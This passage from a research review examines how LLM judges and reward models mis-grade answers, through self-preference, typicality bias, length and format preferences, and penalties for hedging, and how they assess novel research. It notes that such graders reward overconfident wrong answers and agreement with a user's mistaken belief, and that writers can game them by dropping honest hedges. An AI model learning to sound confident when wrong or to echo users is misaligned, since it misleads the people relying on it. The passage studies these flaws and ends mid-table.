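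A real judge can do better than this, since recognizing a correct answer is often easier than finding it. Roytburg and colleagues' figures, before any correction for guessing, give an estimate of how much better. On the MMLU questions that Qwen2.5-72B got wrong, it preferred its own answer to the correct one with an average probability of 62.0%. When another model had written the wrong answer, Qwen preferred it with a probability of 42.7%. Only the difference of 19.3 points is self-preference. But someone with a correct answer is equally harmed if the judge rejects it out of confusion rather than bias.

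An answer can also differ from the judge's own only in style. That probably puts it at less of a disadvantage, judging by the family lift of 6.7 points.

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two judges that each reject 30% of correct answers will both reject only 9% of them if their mistakes are independent, but the full 30% if their mistakes always coincide. New correct claims may be closer to the second case, because a claim missing from public text is missing from the training data of every model trained on that text. These studies can't confirm this because they used exam questions whose answers were already known, and some models got them right.

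## What reward models learn from human preferences: typical wording, length and format

A reward model can also learn to favor familiar answers from the human choices it is trained to predict. When two answers are equally correct, people tend to rate the one with more typical wording as more helpful, and a reward model that predicts their ratings well will do the same. This effect looks modest in the ratings that researchers have analyzed. Length, formatting and expressions of doubt can have larger effects on both reward models and LLM judges, sometimes making them prefer a wrong answer to a right one. New claims often differ from familiar ones in these features, but the experiments so far have used facts that were already known.

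### Typicality bias in human ratings

Trained assistants tend to give nearly the same response every time to a request that has many good ones, a problem called mode collapse. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same joke each time. The researchers argue that biased preference data would cause mode collapse even if the training algorithm and reward model, which earlier research mostly blamed, were perfect. People tend to like and believe text that is easy to process or fits what they expect, so raters should favor conventional answers, a tendency the researchers call typicality bias.

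They write the reward that an answer gets from raters as

reward = true quality + α × log P(answer | prompt) + prompt term

Here P is the probability that a base model assigns to the answer, and the prompt term is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The weight α measures the bias toward typical wording. There is no bias when α is zero, and when it is positive, the more probable of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

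To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had the same correctness rating. They computed each answer's average log probability per token under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM-4.5. They then fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to the helpfulness ratings, using α times the difference in average log probability as the difference in scores.

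The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49 when the analysis included all 28,283 pairs and controlled for the difference in correctness.

An α of 0.57 means that, with the usual gap between two matched answers, the more typical one wins about 59% of the time instead of 50%. The reported odds imply that this gap is about 0.6 in average log probability, which makes the perplexity of the less typical answer about 1.8 times that of the other.

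As in the studies of LLM judges, other differences between the answers could explain part of this. Two answers with the same correctness rating can still differ in clarity or length, which can affect both ratings and predictability. The formula for the matched pairs has no term for clarity or length, so α includes any effect they have.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also used five smaller base models to count how often the preferred answer in four more preference datasets was the more likely one under the base model. The rates ran from 51.6% to 61.7%, where 50% would mean no relationship. These counts don't control for correctness, and GPT-4, rather than people, labeled one of the datasets, UltraFeedback.

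### How training sharpens the bias

In RLHF, the model in training tries to maximize

average reward − β × average of log(new probability / base probability)

The second term is the penalty for drifting away from the base model, and β sets its size. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This means that reward − β × log(new probability / base probability) must be the same for every answer, which gives

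new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

Now put the biased reward into this formula. The typicality term becomes exp((α/β) × log P), which is the base probability raised to the power α/β. The prompt term multiplies every answer by the same amount and cancels out. The result is

new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, and the base model gives one a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. If α is zero, training doesn't change these probabilities. If α/β is 1, training squares them to 0.64 and 0.04, then rescales them to sum to 1, which gives about 0.94 and 0.06. The rarer answer drops from one response in 5 to one in 17.

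If the rarer answer is better, it can overcome the bias, but only by a margin. Its reward is higher only if its true quality exceeds the other's by more than

α × log(0.8 / 0.2) = α × log 4 ≈ 1.39α

In best-of-N selection, the rarer answer wins only if it is better than the common one by more than this margin. With α at 1, unbiased raters would choose an answer that is better by exactly this margin 80% of the time, but in best-of-N it would only tie. The margin is larger in RLHF because the penalty also favors whatever the base model found likely. For the trained model to give the rarer answer more often than the common one, the difference in true quality must exceed (α + β) × log 4.

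The measured 0.57 needs rescaling before it is used in these formulas, because Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token, while the derivation uses the probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, the average is a hundredth of the total, so 0.57 becomes 0.0057. With β at 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.06, and the two answers in the example end up with probabilities of 0.81 and 0.19. Using 0.57 unchanged would give an exponent of 6.7 and almost eliminate the rarer answer.

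Even an exponent of 1.06 matters for long texts, because their total log probabilities can differ widely. If two 100-token answers differ in log probability by 0.6 per token, the exponent lowers the odds of the less typical one by a further factor of about 30. The ratings support the direction of the effect, but its size depends on how the bias works in answers of different lengths, which the study didn't test. The study also fitted α to people's ratings rather than to a reward model's scores, and a reward model might have learned more or less of the bias.

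Typicality bias is probably not the only cause of mode collapse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research that traced the collapse to preference training and found that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity, which fits the theory. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites other work in which some models lost the most diversity during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Zephyr's stories, described earlier, also became much more predictable at that stage. The same paper notes that some models are more varied than the text they should resemble, so collapse isn't inevitable.

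The estimate of α shows roughly how much typicality bias would reduce a new claim's chance of being preferred. In the earlier example of a 100-token answer, one very improbable token lowers the average log probability by 0.062. With α at 0.57, this reduces the answer's chance of winning against an equally good familiar answer from 50% to 49.1%. In a four-token answer, the same token would reduce it to about 29%. These figures are calculated, not measured, and the second extends the fitted line well beyond the usual gap in average log probability between two answers. They suggest that typicality bias in ratings is a minor problem for a new claim explained in ordinary prose but could be a serious one for a claim given as a bare phrase.

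### Rewards for a particular model's style

Text can also be typical of one model rather than of text in general. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five reward models favor such text. The five included the leader of the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time and an older reward model built on the language model DeBERTa.

They took 2,400 prompts from real conversations, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The answers came from 24 language models. Ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families then computed how likely each of the 4,800 answers was. An answer that every model finds likely is merely predictable, so Fein and colleagues subtracted what the models had in common:

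relative likelihood = model's log probability per byte − median for the other nine models

They divided by bytes because models split text into tokens differently. An answer has a high relative likelihood under Qwen2.5-7B, for example, if that model predicts it unusually well compared with the other models. Finally, they computed the rank correlation between relative likelihood and reward. The table gives the results for five of the ten models, with one column for each reward model.

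| Style of | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.11 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.07 |

The average correlation, ignoring signs, was about 0.1 for each reward model, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in how answers rank. The largest, 0.37, corresponds to about 14%.

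All five reward models gave higher rewards to text that resembled Qwen2.5-7B's, including the two built on Llama and the one built on DeBERTa, so they don't simply favor text like that of related models. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B gave slightly lower rewards to text typical of Qwen3-0.6B (−0.05), although the two share a base. Its preferences also varied within a model family, since its strongest positive correlation was with one Qwen2.5 model and its strongest negative correlation was with another.

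Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models learned these styles from preference data, much of which contains answers by Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Answer quality could also explain part of the pattern, because Qwen2.5-7B is stronger than Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama-2-7B, and a stronger model may predict good answers relatively easily. The correlations also pool answers to different prompts. Bradley-Terry training compares answers only within a prompt, so a reward model may score all the answers to one prompt above all the answers to another. If the higher-scoring prompts happen to suit Qwen2.5-7B, a correlation would appear even if the reward model had no preference for its style.

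This test doesn't measure typicality bias, because subtracting the median removes most of what makes text typical in general. Its relevance to new claims is also indirect. A researcher who writes without a popular model might get a slightly lower score for the same claim, but the test didn't include researchers' own writing.

### Length: from a bonus to a penalty

Length bias is the best-known effect of this kind. Earlier work reviewed by Lukassen and colleagues found that LLM judges favor longer answers more than people do. But recent reward models can favor shorter answers instead.

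Fein and colleagues showed this with grade-school math problems. For each problem, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. It then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words without changing the answer. The table gives the share of problems on which each reward model preferred the correct solution to the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution |
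|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about equally long, but it usually chose the correct solution when that one was longer. The four recent models did 7.5 to 25 points worse when the correct solution was longer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this overcorrected.

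A grader can reasonably mark down padding, but not so much that a wrong solution scores higher than a correct one. The long solutions might also have contained new mistakes. The penalty doesn't seem to apply to ordinary differences in length. When a small Llama model wrote 64 solutions to each of several hundred math problems, the four recent reward models' scores were almost unrelated to length, with average correlations between −0.02 and 0.03, compared with 0.30 for DeBERTa.

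In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave LLM judges pairs of summaries and added cues that carried no evidence about quality. Wordiness and a confident tone influenced both the judges' verdicts and their explanations, even when the underlying summaries were identical. A judge's explanation is therefore an unreliable guide to whether style affected its verdict.

### Lists, bold type and links

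*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) showed that a reward model can acquire a bias from very little data. The researchers first removed every example containing a list from a preference dataset. A reward model trained on the remaining examples was neutral, choosing the version with a list over the same answer without one 51% of the time. Adding a few pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected one did not was enough to bias the model toward lists.

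| Share of list-favoring pairs added | Preference for the version with a list |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

The original dataset had about 71,600 pairs before the lists were removed, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. Because this was an experiment, it shows that biased pairs can cause the preference for lists. It doesn't show that ordinary pairs have as strong an effect. The added pairs differed only in format, so the reward model could learn nothing else from them, whereas in ordinary pairs the better answer usually differs in content too.

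Models trained with the reward model then picked up the bias. After preference training, a version of Llama 3 that already tended to use lists and bold type used them more often. This happened even when the reward model was trained on data without lists or bold type. That reward model still had a slight preference for bold (57.5%).

Existing graders also had strong format preferences. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested seven graders on 200 pairs of answers for each format, with the answers in each pair identical except for that format. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type 89.5% of the time, the one with a list 75.8% and the one with a link 87.3%. The other six graders chose the version with a link between 27% and 84.8% of the time. In records of people's and GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers, both favored longer answers, lists and bold type, but only GPT-4 favored links.

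Graders might take a link, like a citation, as a sign that a claim is true. Zhou, Huang and colleagues include this "authority bias" in their benchmark. In their example, an invented reference work supports the claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) has a similar test item, which cites a made-up 2021 paper that "documented" that phones die if charged past 100%. According to the review of earlier work in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), appeals to authority raise judges' scores even when the prompt warns against them.

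In an example from the same paper, two judges used tools to check whether an AI agent had moved a database correctly, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One judge had also seen a false warning attributed to an expert. It deferred to the expert and failed the work, scoring it 0.70 instead of 0.99. This is only one case, but it suggests that a judge can reject a result even after verifying it.

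### Vague answers and jargon

A longer answer may also have more lists and technical terms, so comparing preferred and rejected answers can't isolate the effect of one feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) changed one feature at a time. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add a feature, such as jargon, and then rewrote the new version to remove it. Graders compared the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting should have affected both.

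The researchers did this for length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. The graders were four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Three people also judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority vote.

Across all the features, the graders disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The graders preferred the list version 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs, which is worse than guessing. The LLM judges differed most from people on length and vagueness.

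The vagueness result matters here because most of the questions came from researchers in natural language processing. The vague versions mentioned many points without explaining them, while the originals made fewer and more specific claims. A new result is usually a specific claim, so a grader that favors vague answers could rank it below a broad survey of accepted claims. Zhou, Huang and colleagues list the opposite bias, in which judges favor numbers and other specifics. Both biases could be real, since a grader may reward an answer for covering many points and also reward each point for sounding precise.

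To find the source of these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork preference data, which all four reward models were trained on. When only one answer in a pair used a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

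Reward models thus seem to exaggerate tendencies in their data. The evidence is stronger for lists than for jargon, because the 2024 experiment shows that biased pairs can cause the preference for lists. The 54.4% lean toward jargon is slight, and reward models may have learned to favor jargon because it often accompanies something else in the training data, such as real expertise.

### Doubt and confidence

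Hedging has a larger and more consistent effect than length. Fein and colleagues tested it by starting some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argue that a reward model able to answer the question should rank plain correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers and plain wrong answers.

The five reward models didn't follow this order. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Fein and colleagues tested each model on four sets of questions, and in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the hedged correct answer lost to the unhedged wrong one more often than it won. On math problems, Skywork-Llama-8B, the leader of the RewardBench 2 ranking, chose the hedged correct answer only 26.5% of the time.

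The reward models also usually scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one, which would teach a model in training to sound sure when it is mistaken. The one clear exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, where it scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time.

LLM judges penalize doubt as well. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) used 2,000 answers by GPT-4 and Bing's chatbot to factual questions, which people had already marked as right or wrong. GPT-4o added phrases of confidence or doubt without changing the facts, and human annotators checked the results. Five judges then marked each answer with a reference answer in front of them. For GPT-4's correct answers, two of the judges had these acceptance rates:

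| Judge | Plain | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |

Phrases such as "I'm not sure" made the smaller judge stricter with both correct and wrong answers. They caused it to reject about half of the correct answers, but also raised its accuracy on wrong answers from 46.8% to 87.2%. The phrases barely affected the larger judge. Human judges ignored them and based their verdicts on correctness.

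The reference answer makes this a clear test of bias, because the judge only has to compare two answers and the writer's doubts are irrelevant. Without a reference, a hedge can be useful evidence, since people who say they are unsure are wrong more often than people who say they are certain.

Larger judges still penalized hedging when they had to choose between two answers. Adding hedges to a stronger model's answers switched more than 30% of the judges' preferences to a weaker model's answers. All five judges, including GPT-4o, date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

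### A new claim against a familiar one

A grader in 1982 might receive two answers about the cause of ulcers. One blames acid in a short, confident paragraph with several references. The other, Marshall's, says that bacteria might be the cause, explains at length how they could survive in the stomach, and has few earlier papers to cite. If the style biases measured on known facts also apply to new claims, they would affect how the grader judges Marshall's answer in several ways.

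The word "might" would probably lower the score of Marshall's claim the most. Hedging lowered scores in every reward model that Fein and colleagues tested, and new claims need hedges more often than established ones because the evidence for them is usually incomplete. Some of this penalty would be fair in 1982, when the grader had no reference answer and Marshall's doubts were informative.

A reward model like DeBERTa would score Marshall's answer higher for its long explanation, but a recent one might score it lower. The math experiment probably overstates the harm from added length, because it added words to solutions that were already complete, whereas a new claim may be hard to understand without the extra explanation. Technical terms could also raise the score, since reward models tend to favor jargon. But those tests used established terms, and a term that Marshall had just invented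 might only make his answer harder to predict.

The shortage of references is harder to fix. Marshall could cite work on related bacteria, but nobody had yet published the result he was reporting. An answer that repeats a popular mistake can often cite a source for it, and a dishonest writer can invent one.

Users may also state a belief in their question, and a new claim is likely to contradict it. Fein and colleagues tested the effect of such beliefs on questions that a reward model could already answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models preferred the response that agreed with the user 24% to 63% of the time. If a patient wrote "I think it's stress", this kind of grader could reject an answer about bacteria that it would otherwise have accepted.

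All of these disadvantages except contradicting the user come from how a claim is presented, so a writer can reduce them by cutting hedges, adding a list and writing more confidently. These changes would make Marshall's answer less honest. They also wouldn't help the grader separate true new claims from false ones, because a paragraph blaming ulcers on a houseplant fungus would gain just as much from them.

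## How do judges treat new research?

A judge can get new research wrong in at least three ways. It can be wrong about whether work is new, for instance by missing that a proposal repeats an older paper. It can reward work that only looks new, such as a question phrased as a gap in the literature but with little substance. Or it can give low grades to work that is both new and good. A judge can make one of these errors without the others. In 1982, for example, a judge could have called Marshall's report highly original and still rejected it.

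Judges give high novelty scores to research questions written by AI, even when experts prefer the questions behind published papers. Some open models score disruptive papers lower than human reviewers do, but the difference is small and uncertain. When choosing between research proposals, most models do about as well as guessing, and there is little evidence that a bias against new ideas is the reason.

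### Measuring novelty from citations

Large studies usually estimate a paper's novelty from citations, because asking experts to rate thousands of papers would take too long. In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) took three citation-based measures of novelty from SciSciNet, a public database of scientific papers.

The disruption index depends on what later authors cite:

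disruption = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite it and at least one of them, and c is the number that cite only the references. The index runs from −1 to 1. Suppose 60 later papers on ulcers cite Marshall's study but not the older work it cites, 20 cite both, and 20 cite only the older work. The index is then 0.4, because most authors treat the study as a fresh start. If 20 cited only Marshall's study and 60 cited both, the index would be −0.4, and the study would count as consolidating the older work.

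The novelty and conventionality indices come from a paper's own reference list. Brian Uzzi and colleagues introduced them in 2013. For every pair of journals in the list, they calculated

z = (how often the pair occurs in the literature − how often chance predicts) / standard deviation

A high z means authors often cite the two journals together. The median z of all the pairs measures conventionality. The 10th percentile measures novelty because it reflects the most unusual pairs, and a lower value means a more novel paper. So a paper can be both conventional and novel if most of its journal pairs are common and a few are unusual.

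### Open models as peer reviewers

Akella and colleagues collected 28,033 papers with human reviewers' scores. Most came from ICLR and NeurIPS, two machine learning conferences, between 2017 and 2023. Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored each paper from 1 to 10 based on its full text.

The models' average scores ran from 7.6 to 9.0, while most human scores lay between 3 and 7. The models were off by only 0.55 to 1.02 points on papers that people rated 7 or higher, but by 4.5 to 6.2 points on those rated 3 or lower. Akella and colleagues conclude from this that the models do a decent job on strong papers, but a program that gave every paper an 8 would show much the same pattern. The correlation between model and human scores never exceeded about 0.15.

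Models that give generous scores could still rank new work lower, which would matter at a conference with limited places. To see what kind of paper the models ranked higher, the researchers compared the scores with the citation measures on a smaller set of papers.

| Correlation of scores with | Human reviewers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Citations after five years | 0.14 | 0.21 (gpt-oss-120b) |
| Disruption index | −0.09 | −0.21 (gpt-oss-120b, the strongest) |
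| Novelty index | −0.10 | 0.04 to 0.10 (most models) |
| Conventionality index | −0.13 | 0.05 to 0.15 |

The disruption row comes closest to showing a bias against new work. Both people and models gave lower scores to more disruptive papers, and this tendency was stronger in the models. But the effect is small. A correlation of −0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation in scores, and −0.09 for less than 1%.

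Whether the difference between −0.21 and −0.09 could be due to chance also depends on the number of papers. For the smaller set, Akella and colleagues give only two counts, 339 papers for gpt-oss-120b and 976 for another model, Qwen3-Next. On 339 papers, the difference is about 1.7 standard errors, which chance could produce fairly easily. On 976, it would be about 2.9, which is harder to attribute to chance.

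### Which way does the novelty index run?

At face value, the last two rows of the table show that the models favor both novelty and conventionality, while human reviewers disfavor both. This is possible because a paper can be novel in some ways and conventional in others. Uzzi and colleagues found that papers combining mostly conventional references with a few unusual pairs were about twice as likely as others to become highly cited.

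A simpler explanation is that the novelty figures are raw z-scores, on which a high number means less novelty. Akella and colleagues don't state the direction of the scale. The 10th percentile and the median of the same list tend to rise and fall together, so raw scores would usually give the two indices correlations with the same sign. Both correlations are in fact positive for the models and negative for people. If this reading is right, the models slightly favor papers with familiar combinations of references and human reviewers slightly favor unusual ones, which would fit the disruption result. If the scale was reversed so that high means novel, the models slightly favor novelty. The positive correlation isn't evidence that models reward new work until someone checks the sign.

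### Problems with the comparison

Akella and colleagues chose the smaller set in a way that puts human reviewers at a disadvantage. They describe it as containing highly cited papers that reviewers rated either high or low, and less cited papers that reviewers rated high. It leaves out the less cited papers that reviewers rated low, where the reviewers' doubts proved right.

An invented example with 400 papers shows how much this can matter. If there are 100 papers in each combination of liked or disliked and highly cited or little cited, reviewers' opinions have no correlation with citations. If the 100 papers that were both disliked and little cited are then removed, all of the remaining disliked papers are highly cited but only half of the liked ones are, and the correlation drops to −0.5. The real effect must have been milder, since the human correlation with citations was still positive.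 But it makes the models' apparent advantage in predicting citations hard to trust, and it could have shifted the disruption figures in either direction.

The models' scores may also reflect how the papers were later received. The models are newer than the papers, so their training text probably included many of the papers and later work citing them. A model that recognizes a famous paper can give it a high score without judging it well. Human reviewers scored the same papers before anyone had cited them.

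The citation measures also have problems. The novelty index is based on which journals a paper cites, not what it claims, so a paper with a revolutionary claim and an ordinary reference list counts as conventional. The disruption index depends on how complete the database is. If the database has no references for a paper, b and c are both zero, and the index is 1 as soon as anyone cites the paper. Even when the records are complete, a paper that ignores related work can score high on disruption, though a reviewer may have good reason to mark it down.

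More importantly, neither index measures correctness, and a false result can send a field in a new direction for years. To show that models penalize good new papers, a study would need papers whose results someone has checked, not just data on how later papers cited them. Akella and colleagues' results only hint that open models may favor work that builds on the existing literature, as human reviewers do, and perhaps more strongly.

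### Questions that look new

Research questions are easier to assess than papers because they have no method or result to check. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, used them to test whether judges can tell what is novel. They started with 746 well-cited computer science papers from 2025 and early 2026. They used Google's Gemini models to identify the gaps in earlier work that each paper addressed and to write out the questions it tried to answer. This produced 1,434 reference questions.

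Six models then read the earlier papers and wrote five questions of their own for each reference question. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored all the questions from 0 to 3 for originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap. They did this twice, once with each question on its own and once with the reference and the five generated questions side by side.

GPT-5.5's questions did best. The table shows how often the judges scored the best of its five questions above or below the reference on non-obviousness. The rest were ties.

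| Judge | Alone: above | Alone: below | Side by side: above | Side by side: below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.5% | 7.1% | 79.3% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3% | 7.6% | 53.3% | 7.5% |

When the judges saw the questions together, the share of cases in which both put GPT-5.5 ahead rose from 27.2% to 49.1%, and from 38.4% to 46.0% for originality. Sinhahajari and colleagues call the high scores a "novelty mirage".

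The win rates alone don't show a mirage, because they compare the best of five generated questions with a single reference. If a judge ranked the six questions at random, one of the generated questions would come first in five cases out of six, or 83%. Gemini's 79.3% is no higher than that. Ties complicate the comparison, but even with ties, a judge with no preference would put the reference above all five at most one time in six, or about 17%. Gemini did so 39.6% of the time against the questions of Qwen3-30B, the weakest of the six models, so it clearly rated Qwen's typical question as less novel than the reference. The figures for GPT-5.5 would fit either a preference for its questions or no preference.

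### What the experts preferred

The stronger evidence comes from 50 of the cases, in which two human experts compared the reference with the best of GPT-5.5's questions without knowing where either came from. They judged only non-obviousness, using the same scoring guide as the models.

| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the reference | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 7 | 39 | 4 |
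| Expert 2 | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

The judges and the first expert had strong and opposite preferences. The second expert also preferred the reference, but the 28 to 19 split could easily be due to chance.

Choosing the best of five could have widened the gap. If the judges' own scores determined the choice, the chosen question would tend to be one they had overrated, and other readers, even unbiased ones, would on average rate it lower. A fairer test would give the experts and the judges one GPT-5.5 question chosen at random.

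The evaluators also agreed on individual cases not much more often than chance would predict. The two experts gave the same verdict 60% of the time, but they would have agreed about 50% of the time by chance because both usually preferred the reference. The experts and judges generally favored different sides, so agreement between them was lower. The first expert and Gemini agreed 22% of the time, compared with about 19% by chance.

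Sinhahajari and colleagues' experts explained their preference by saying that many generated questions copied the form of a research gap but were narrow and too close to the background papers. When the researchers scored narrowness separately, the results matched the experts' verdicts better. The judges may therefore be able to notice this fault but not count it when they are asked about novelty.

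An automated similarity measure would have missed the problem. The researchers converted each question and each background paper's contributions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The reference questions were closer to the background papers than GPT-5.5's questions were (0.612 compared with 0.590 when there was one background paper). By this measure, GPT-5.5's questions were slightly less familiar, although the experts thought they were less original.

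AI style is a less likely explanation here than for the short stories described earlier, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had worded the references too. Self-preference doesn't fit well either, because Gemini preferred the best of GPT-5.5's questions to the reference 79.3% of the time and the best of its own 69.7% of the time.

Hindsight is harder to rule out, because every reference question came from a published paper that had already been cited. A judge that had seen the paper in training might call its question less novel because someone had already asked it. An expert who knew the paper might rate the question higher because it had proved fruitful. The six models had probably not memorized the papers' questions, since when they wrote their own, even the best of the five usually shared only a broad topic with the reference. But a model can still recognize a question it would not have written itself.

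### Choosing between proposals

Whoever judges a research proposal has to decide whether the project is worth doing before there are any results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models make the same choices as AI safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

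At first, the researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only clear cases, in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs. Other researchers who had not taken part in that discussion agreed with the chosen labels an estimated 77% of the time.

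The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, and the best of 19 independent guessers would score almost 60% on average. Fable 5 probably has some real ability, though, because its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released after Fable 5, scored near chance, so newer models have not clearly improved.

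Part of the gap comes from differences in how researchers and models judged the proposals. A researcher spent about six minutes on each proposal and four more discussing it, and the discussion helped, whereas the models judged alone. The labels are also opinions, since nobody carried out the projects to see which produced better research.

Baig and colleagues found one cause of the models' mistakes with no obvious link to novelty. The models gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question it was written for, although they, like the researchers, were instructed not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. This figure and its overall score imply that it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. With the question hidden, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17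 percentage points.

This habit could still put unusual proposals at a disadvantage, because a proposal that rethinks the problem may look like a poor answer to the question as stated. In one recorded discussion, a researcher criticized a proposal for "just executing the prompt", which a model with this habit would probably have counted in its favor. But 18 pairs are too few to tell how often the more original proposal loses this way.

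The test also covers a limited range of ideas. One model wrote all the proposals, and LLM graders removed weaker ones before any researcher saw them. If those graders gave strange ideas low scores, the strangest would have been among those removed.

### Choosing experiments

Models do much better when they can learn from results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. For each problem, the model designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the result, and the model decided what to try next. Every model used the same coding agent, so differences in programming ability should not have affected the scores.

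Sherburn measured taste by how much computing a model's experiments needed. A model that matches an expert's score with half the computing gets a taste score of 2. Models were compared with the best expert attempt on each problem, from a pool of 24 recruited experts with at least two per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt. The interval is wide because the study had only eight problems, but all of it lies above 1, the experts' level.

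This is compatible with the results on proposals. A model that judges a proposal has to rely on its existing assumptions about which ideas work. A model that chooses experiments soon gets results that show whether it was wrong, and a mistaken assumption wastes some computing rather than the whole project. Sherburn also used measured scores as the standard, while Baig and colleagues used researchers' opinions.

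The result also doesn't show that Opus 5.5 judges unusual ideas fairly. A model could do well on these problems by choosing conventional experiments in a sensible order. If it dismissed an unusual experiment that would have worked better, its score would reflect the mistake only if one of the experts had tried that experiment or something equally good.

Another way to test research taste is to compare a model's ideas with what researchers went on to do. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with work that the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities' broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. This tests models as authors rather than judges, and its standard favors expected ideas, because an excellent idea that nobody pursued in 2026 would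 count as a miss.

### Does disagreement rise with novelty?

A judge has the bias defined earlier only if its errors rise with novelty. Disagreement with experts alone doesn't show this, because the judge may be wrong just as often when the better proposal is the more familiar one. To detect the bias, a study has to compare the judge's accuracy on new and familiar work of equal quality.

None of these studies reports that comparison. Akella and colleagues measured novelty but had no independent measure of which papers were good. Sinhahajari and colleagues had experts' verdicts on 50 cases but compared questions from two sources rather than questions known to differ in novelty.

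An appendix to *TASTE* comes closest to testing how judges treat new research. Baig and colleagues asked five judges which proposal in each pair was newer compared with the existing safety literature and, separately, which would matter more if someone completed it. They then correlated these ratings with each judge's own preferences and with the researchers' labels.

| Judge | Novelty and own preference | Novelty and labels | Importance and own preference | Importance and labels |
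|---|---|---|---|---|
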